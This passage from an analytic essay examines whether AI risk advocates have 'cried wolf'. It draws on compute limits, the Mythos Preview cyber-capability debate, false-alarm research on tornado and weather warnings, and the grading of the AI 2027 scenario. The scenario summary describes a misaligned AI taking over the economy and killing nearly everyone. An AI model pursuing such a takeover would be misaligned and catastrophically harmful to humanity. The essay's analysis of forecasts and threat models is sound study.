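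Proposals to regulate models by the number of floating-point operations (individual calculations) used to train them have the same problem. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggested strict rules for models trained with about 10²³ operations, roughly what GPT-3 had needed. The limit would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model that people were soon downloading and adapting by the thousand. A Californian bill set its limit at 10²⁶. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, wanted to exclude models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm.

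Supporters of a low compute limit do not necessarily think existing models are dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed banning training above 10²⁴ operations, well below what today's leading models use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says those models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so the world is like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake.

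Better algorithms also let the same amount of computing achieve about three times as much each year, according to the estimate MIRI cites. If the ban took effect in two years, 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ do now, which is more than it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. This is a coherent case for caution. But the ban would also have large downsides, and if AI turns out to become dangerous only far beyond this level, people will remember MIRI as having wanted to ban harmless software.

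### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which could use it to secure important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" and did not claim that the model could end the world.

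Sceptics suspected exaggeration, since a company that calls its product alarmingly powerful is also advertising it. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had caused no disaster. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video explaining the danger, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated it, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

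Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June. It combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Part of the confusion came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a "step up" over earlier models.

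The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

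The restriction may have prevented attacks, which would make this a heeded warning, but no one can observe what attackers would have done with the model. GPT-5.5 is a poor comparison because it was worse at writing exploits. Anthropic also released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders could still test, without waiting for a disaster, whether the model had the abilities Anthropic described. An advocate who wants credit for a warning should include a claim that can be tested this way.

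### The search for a refuted prediction

Accusing people who warn about AI of crying wolf implies that specific predictions of AI catastrophe have already failed. Around January 2025, an AI safety supporter writing on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for such predictions. The writer checked several published accusations and found that none of them cited one. Well-known documents such as the pause letter gave no date for a disaster. One accusation was aimed at Hinton, who in 2023 had expected AI smarter than humans within five to 20 years, and the period he gave does not end until 2043.

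The writer then asked on Twitter for examples. No reply gave a specific prediction that events had refuted. However, one reader said the protest group Stop AI had once claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, and had since removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but thought it plausible. The writer also conceded that calls for very low computing limits had made advocates look alarmist.

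This is useful evidence against the idea that advocates have a long list of failed doomsday dates, but the search was not thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably sympathetic, and the person judging the replies was on the advocates' side. The search also covered only catastrophes, which leaves out smaller failures. A critic reports that the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2, thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion of damage than under $1 million. No damage near $1 billion seems to have come to light.

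A less flattering reason the list is empty is that Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates that he could miss. The forum writer risked being wrong by setting a deadline, saying it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years, or by about 2035.

### The comparison with population forecasts

A critic can fairly object that these distinctions give advocates an excuse for every failure. If nothing happens, they can say that the warning was early, that it worked, or that the chance was always small. Advocates can answer this objection only by committing themselves beforehand, as the forum writer did. An excuse first offered after the deadline deserves little weight.

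In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares AI risk warnings to two earlier ones. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer simulation to support similar fears. Recht argues that AI risk advocates also start from an exponential curve, use charts to make their fears look objective, and ask people to admire their correct predictions while overlooking the wrong ones.

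The comparison with Ehrlich is uncomfortable because he was right about population growth. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, but the famines he expected did not follow, largely because farmers grew far more food. Someone could likewise forecast AI capabilities accurately and still be wrong about the catastrophe. Ehrlich's defenders can't easily claim that people heeded his warning, since the research behind the new crop varieties began long before his book. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example for Recht because its main scenario put the collapse in the 21st century, so its warning could still prove correct.

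Recht also doubts that advocates deserve credit even for their accurate predictions. In his view, scenarios such as AI 2027 are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what technology companies already plan to do with trillions of dollars. This is partly true, but most experts could read the same plans and still expected slower progress. Recht still sees cause for alarm, writing that the companies' desires "are what should scare us".

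## What false alarms do to later trust

False alarms seem to make people respond less to later warnings, as critics who bring up Ehrlich or the year 2000 bug assume. But the effect was small in the largest experiment, and some surveys did not find it. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue many warnings and people soon learn whether they were right.

In early laboratory work described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks, cancelled the threat, and observed how they reacted when he repeated it. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites the book and reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. However, fear in a laboratory differs from behaviour in a storm, and later researchers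 have mostly studied real warnings or run experiments that pay people to make decisions.

### Tornado warnings

In the years before 2015, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning lasted. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare outcomes in places with high and low ratios.

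Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings issued without a tornado occurring). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, an otherwise similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. These effects are large, but the casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

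For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. People were less likely to report having protected themselves if they lived in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A share ten percentage points higher went with an estimated drop of about 18% in the odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% in the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and the researchers urged "significant caution".

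Most of the people interviewed thought false alarms were rare, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2. After the researchers controlled for other factors, these ratings did not depend on the share of warnings that were false in a person's county, but people who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms. The ratings also did not predict how people responded to warnings. People may learn from false alarms without counting them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter.

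*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people about their trust in the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. People who thought it made more errors trusted it less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. The survey measured only attitudes and intentions. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found nearly the opposite in the southeastern United States. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict protective action, and people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter. This may be because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice the false ones and act on the rest.

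### Experiments with money at stake

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, assigned 2,000 UK residents to different forecasts, which avoided the hidden differences that researchers can't rule out when they compare places. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather was extreme and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, which counted as a warning at 60% or more, and stated how much they would pay for protection. One randomly chosen season determined their actual payment.

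Over the first nine seasons, a group with accurate forecasts got false alarms 13% of the time, and a group whose forecasts exaggerated the danger got them 48% of the time. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast. Among people who then received a warning, those who had previously seen exaggerated forecasts offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 for those who had seen accurate ones. The difference is about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. People who had experienced many false alarms still offered more when the stated probability was higher.

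In one experiment, students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights (LeClerc 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*; LeClerc and Joslyn 2015, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*). Salting cost $1,000 in play money and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised some students to salt when that chance was above a threshold, which differed between groups, and half of these students also saw the probability of freezing. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 nights, and the analysis covered 354 students.

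| Advice to salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6), advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was lowest where false alarms were most common, but the differences were modest. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, on how closely students followed the advice, or on the quality of their decisions. At 40%, students followed the advice no more than would be expected by chance, probably because the advice had missed most of the freezing nights. At the 20% threshold, adding the probability to the advice improved decisions and made students follow the advice more, and it may have raised trust (p = 0.09).

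*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who call a boy an alarmist when no wolf comes, even though he had put the chance at only 5%. LeClerc's students were more reasonable. But in one of his earlier experiments, students who saw a chance of freezing between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice at those odds.

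### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% described one issued without good cause. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, most people counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, even if it didn't overflow. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high. The forecast of an extreme event was right, but damage on the coast also depended on the tide and the shape of the shoreline. Someone living on an undamaged stretch might remember the warning as a false alarm, even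 though officials didn't record it as one.

The studies also measure different things. A person may trust forecasters less but still go to the basement, because going takes so little effort. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. Other people respond late. Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, a town with a history of false sirens, who would now wait to find out whether the danger was real. A survey that records only whether people acted would miss this potentially fatal delay.

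The experiments by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues and by LeClerc are the best evidence that false alarms cause the decline, because the researchers controlled who received them, but participants had only a few pounds or dollars at stake. The tornado studies involve real danger but can't isolate the effect of false alarms as clearly. Together, the experiments and the tornado studies make a small or moderate effect more likely than no effect or a total loss of trust like the one in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

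### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Even a small loss of trust per false alarm would matter to premise 3 if each accurate forecast gained even less. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. LeClerc tested a similar idea by giving students one run of forecasts with large errors and one with small errors. When the large errors came first, trust did not recover during the better forecasts that followed.

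In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, learning that the adviser was accurate moved participants about five percentage points further towards the adviser's guess than getting no feedback did. Learning that the adviser was inaccurate moved them about 26 points less far than no feedback. If each miss lowers trust about five times as much as each hit raises it, then as a rough estimate, an adviser has to be right about 84% of the time to gain trust overall.

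That figure probably exaggerates the problem for AI risk advocates. The participants trusted their advisers heavily from the start, so their trust had more room to fall than to rise. An advocate whom most listeners ignore has more trust to gain than to lose. The asymmetry should matter most to advocates who already have an audience's confidence, including those who have just earned it with a good forecast.

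Failing to warn can also destroy trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes an evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 that people later judged justified, although the feared eruption did not come. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. An advocate who stays silent about AI risk to protect their reputation could therefore lose it anyway.

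### How declining response raises the threshold

Under the basic rule, a warning is worth giving when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss. This rule ignores how a false alarm affects responses to later warnings. Suppose that each household in a village guards its own sheep. Turning out costs a household 1 and always saves its flock, while an unguarded attack costs it 100, so the basic threshold is 1%. Now suppose that after each false alarm, a tenth of the households that turned out stop responding. If 80% respond at first, 72% respond after one false alarm, 65% after two and 28% after ten.

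The boy expects to give one more warning later, when the chance of a wolf will be 50%. A household that responds to it will save 49 on average (half of 100, minus 1). A false alarm today makes a tenth of the responding households miss that saving, which is an average loss of 4.9 for each household that responds today. If *p* is the chance of a wolf today, warning now is worthwhile when

100*p* − 1 > 4.9 × (1 − *p*)

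which means when *p* is above about 5.6%, compared with 1% under the basic rule. If there will be five such warnings later and the lost households never come back, the threshold rises to about 20%.

The result depends heavily on how fast people stop responding. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, about three extra false alarms reduced what people would pay by 8%, or roughly 2.5% each. If 2.5% of households stop responding after a false alarm, instead of 10%, the threshold with one later warning is only about 2.2%.

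Whether to warn also depends on how bad later dangers could be. If the later wolf would cost each household 10,000 instead of 100, and a false alarm still makes a tenth of households stop listening, the boy should stay quiet today unless the chance of the smaller loss is above about 83%. An AI risk advocate who expects the worst danger to come last therefore has a strong reason not to raise alarms about minor ones, such as spam from a new language model. This assumes that listeners treat both warnings as the same kind of claim and that correct warnings in the meantime don't persuade anyone to start listening again.

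Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out a more general version. In their simplest case, the share of people who respond equals the forecaster's threshold *w*, so 60% respond to someone who warns only when the chance is at least 60%. If all probabilities are equally common and responding costs almost nothing, the harm prevented is proportional to *w*(1 − *w*²). Warnings then prevent the most harm when *w* is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the basic rule would put the threshold near zero. They note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather.

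Raising the threshold for warnings also has drawbacks. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters began to require stronger evidence before warning, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. In Roulston and Smith's model, a higher threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5% when strong forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms, because forecasters are hardly ever certain enough to persuade such listeners. The same may be true of AI risk. If nobody can be nearly certain of a catastrophe before it begins, an advocate who waits for near-certainty will never give a useful warning.

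### From weather to AI

Someone in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year, all from one official source, and learn within an hour whether each was right. Warnings of AI catastrophe are rare, come from many people who disagree, and may not be proved right or wrong for decades. The size of the effect that false weather alarms have on trust therefore can't be applied to AI, and it is less certain even whether false alarms about AI would raise or lower trust.

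Participants in the experiments lost money when they acted on a false alarm, but most people who heard the 2023 call for a pause lost nothing, since no laboratory paused, so they have less reason to resent it. If a government slowed AI development at great expense and the harm advocates had warned of did not occur, people would probably resent the advocates more.

Most AI warnings have no clear moment of failure, so listeners decide for themselves when one has failed. Trainor and colleagues found that even for tornadoes, people's estimates of how often warnings failed were related to their trust in the forecasters, not to the actual record. People who already distrust AI risk advocates may likewise remember failed predictions that nobody made. This would help explain why critics accuse the movement of crying wolf, even though the supporter who searched for a refuted prediction of catastrophe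 found no confirmed example. Advocates also have fewer chances to recover trust. After a bad week, a weather forecaster can start rebuilding it the next week, while an advocate might wait years for another forecast to be tested.

### When others share the blame

The tornado studies can't show whether one speaker's mistake harms another's credibility, because a single agency issues the warnings. There are signs of such harm in other fields. Thomas complained that people have held the year 2000 bug against climate scientists, and Sacks held the disappointment over GPT-5 against AI risk advocates in general. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has expressed a similar fear for the credibility of AI safety as a whole.

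Listeners are sometimes right to trust a whole group less after one member's false alarm. If ten advocates rely on the same argument and it leads one of them to a bad forecast, the other nine deserve a little less trust too, unless the forecast also depended on something they never believed, such as a particular date for AGI. Few listeners know enough to make this distinction, and a large group has nearly always made at least one bad forecast that people can quote, even if most of its members forecast well.

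Sharing the blame also gives each advocate less reason to be careful. In the village example, suppose ten boys give warnings and a false alarm by any of them harms all ten equally. A boy who counts only his own tenth of the harm will warn whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1.5%, though the village would be better off if he waited until it was above 5.6%. Similarly, a forecaster who makes a bold prediction about AI gets most of the fame if it comes true, so the gamble may be worth taking for the forecaster even though it is a bad risk for everyone else who warns about AI.

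Credit can spread in the same way. Matthews came to trust a whole community, but he already knew the people in it. Someone who knows the advocates only as "doomers" is more likely to hear about a failure that opponents repeat than about a success that mainly other advocates noticed.

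## How AI 2027 was judged before its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known warnings about AI. Published in April 2025, it described how AI might overtake people within three years and perhaps kill them by 2030. Critics and supporters began grading the scenario within months. Over the next year and a half, before 2027 had begun, their verdicts changed several times, and so did the authors' own forecasts.

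### What the scenario predicted

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. In 2025 the first AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable and expensive. During 2026 they get much better at programming and start to speed up AI research. Early in 2027 they come close to fully automating programming, and China steals the weights (the learned parameters) of OpenBrain's best system. AI then begins to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, and by December 2027 it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

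OpenBrain notices signs that its AI is misaligned. Someone leaks the evidence to The New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has an ending for each choice. If the company keeps racing, the AI gradually takes over the economy, builds enough robots and factories to do without people, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the company slows down for a few months, it succeeds in aligning the AI.

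The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland, one of the five, explained their choices in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. They included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months, but never came up with one they found realistic.

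A story as detailed as AI 2027 is bound to be wrong in places. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with. Always choosing the most likely event for each month would have made the story far too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, it probably won't happen next month, but there is about a two-thirds chance that it will happen at least once in three years.

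The authors were less certain about the deaths in 2030 than a reader might think. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

### The likeliest year and the median year

When the scenario came out, 2027 was roughly the authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. It was not their median, the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The two can be years apart, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. In this invented forecast the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029:

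| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 22% | 30% |
| 2028 | 16% | 46% |
| 2029 | 11% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

Someone with this forecast could honestly write a story called "AI 2027" while thinking there was a 70% chance that AGI would not exist by the end of 2027. If AGI did not exist by then, the result would favour a sceptic who had given it a 2% chance over the forecaster by only 1.4 to 1, whereas its arrival would favour the forecaster by 15 to 1.

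The title AI 2027 did not reflect the team's median forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten explained at the launch. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The blog suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was only about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's opening page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

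### GPT-5 and the first verdicts

By then some officials had already judged the scenario. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after the scenario came out. Altman had said it felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every subject. The model set benchmark records but had technical bugs, and OpenAI abruptly cut off access to its older models before reversing the decision. Disappointment with the release prompted Sacks's and Krishnan's posts against the doomers, which Kokotajlo called "deranged and/or dishonest", according to Obsolete.

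He had some reason to be annoyed. GPT-5 fell short of Altman's promises, but *AI 2027* had not predicted anything like them for 2025. Its chapter on the middle of that year is called "Stumbling Agents" and describes social media full of stories about tasks that AI had hilariously bungled. A disappointing summer was fairly close to that prediction, and only about an eighth of the time between publication and the arrival of superintelligence in the story had passed.

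However, Sacks and Krishnan were attacking a general expectation that AGI was near, and the advocates themselves were becoming less sure of it. Most of the people Obsolete's Lovely interviewed said their estimates of when dangerous AI would arrive had moved slightly later over the year. "Thank God we have more time," said Ladish, the researcher who had wanted to stop Llama 2. Toner, who feared for the field's credibility, also pointed out how much estimates had shortened over a longer period. Experts had once expected AGI to be many decades away, and now mostly expected it to be between a few years and 20 years away. She thought a lot of people should be working on it if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

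Toner's argument is sound, but it is hard to make in public just after a government has declared you wrong. Someone who had heard only that AGI was coming in 2027 would naturally take "slightly later than we thought" as a retreat.

### Grading the early chapters

Other people compared the scenario with events more carefully. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* reported that progress was about one month behind, and that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Taking six months to cover five months of the story is a pace of about 83%. At that pace the delay would grow, and the superintelligence predicted for December 2027 would arrive in the middle of 2028.

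This check was also too generous to the scenario. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5% by then and 81% by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own forecast more harshly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 meant that events were on schedule and 0.5 that they were moving half as fast. In February 2026, they estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%, but they thought it fairer to average over categories of prediction.

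In AI 2027, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The predictions behind the 65% figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon for coding was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on the curve used, because the graph originally published with AI 2027 contained a mistake.

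AI 2027 did worst on the measure that matters most to its story, how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters had concluded that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the scenario. Believers could say that AI was still improving at the expected rate from a lower start, while sceptics could say that the speedup meant to drive the intelligence explosion had barely begun.

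About a year after publication, an independent tracker had sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions into six groups. It marked 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on schedule. But none of the six groups is for failed predictions, so the tally is biased towards hits, as early grading usually is.

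The authors graded their own scenario, but they published a spreadsheet of their data, and the outside check in 2025 gave the scenario a higher mark than they did. Lifland told AXRP that two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, had pointed out real problems in the team's model of AI timelines, and that the team had changed the model in response. The critics could find these errors only because the team had published numbers. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value.

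The grade later improved. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the pace was closer to 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

### The forecast moves away and comes back

The authors also kept changing their forecasts. For most of 2026 they focused on the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep, if the alternative were to stop using AI for programming. In November they switched to the "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

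| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

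The table understates how far they moved in November, because automating research is harder than automating programming.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had improved its measurements, new models had done well on them, and time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, down from an earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

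In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried a new method that used "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift of an automated coder, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the automated coder arrives after

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

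The method depends heavily on how much faster AI already makes people work, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees had estimated in April that AI made them four times faster, and starting from that figure would move the date to September 2027. A METR study had found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, and starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029. Lifland's own forecast covered a wider range, with a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

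Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. On 10 November they announced that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

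They admitted that their own model had not predicted this. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the set, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. The November evidence therefore makes the original story look better but their later modelling look worse, so people who trust them because of the story have less reason to trust the forecasts they modelled afterwards.

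The evidence is also rough. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI is responsible for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its share is a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4, and the lower figure would have been much less of a shock. Lifland and colleagues supported their forecast with several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027, with one giving mid-2028. Several of these rely on figures from Anthropic or on the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm the forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

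Other people moved in the same direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who in 2021 expected a gradual transformation, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

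### The title

In the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that the title *AI 2027* was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the title would bring short-term gains but harm more cooperative people, which is another example of the problem of shared blame.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked for Yudkowsky's advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake. In the team's vote on names, Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay. He now thinks only one of his top three would have been better, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which had no date.

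Yudkowsky has also attached a date to a prediction. Another reader reminded him that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030.

If AI 2027 proved two years early, critics would spend 2028 quoting its title, just when the advocates most needed people to listen. Someone else in the discussion overlooked this case and thought the title hardly mattered. They argued that nobody will hold the date against the authors if AI has obviously become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have been no better if it hasn't.

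The title attracted attention. Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was mostly positive and around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks the name made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, but he also thinks many readers updated in the right direction by realising that AGI could come soon. He was disappointed that so few people wrote good rival scenarios, even though the team had offered prizes. Such scenarios would have given later graders something to compare *AI 2027* with.

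### Whether revision is an escape

A more serious objection is that authors who revise their forecast every few months can never be proved wrong. The revisions did confuse people. The AXRP interview, in which Lifland gave dates from the start of 2026, came out in August, four months after he had replaced them. Journalists also attributed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo, although the label beside the graph named Lifland.

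But forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the direction of the changes counts in the authors' favour. People whose predicted dates keep failing always move them later, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. After the November change, their forecast could clearly fail within 14 months. The size of the changes is more worrying. Around the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 about a 20% chance. By November, the authors' estimates for much the same thing ranged from 35% to 65%. Either they got a great deal of new information in those ten months or they overreacted to some of it.

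A grader can keep late revisions from erasing earlier errors by scoring every version of a forecast and weighting each score by how long that version stood. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 40% chance for the first 12 months, 20% for the next eight and 50% for the last 13. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.38 if AGI arrives by then and 0.17 if it doesn't. A sceptic who said 2% throughout would score 0.96 if it arrived and nearly zero if it didn't. A last-minute change would barely affect either forecaster's average. Changing the milestone, as AI 2027's authors have also done, makes this kind of scoring harder, so it would help if they kept publishing a probability for the original one.

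Most of the public will never see such a score and will simply compare the title with the calendar.

### Marcus's charge

Marcus makes a different complaint. He thinks people who say AGI is near oversold today's AI and gave its makers free publicity, which made those companies rich and helped convince the White House that their products were vital to the nation. In his view, the advocates wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception".

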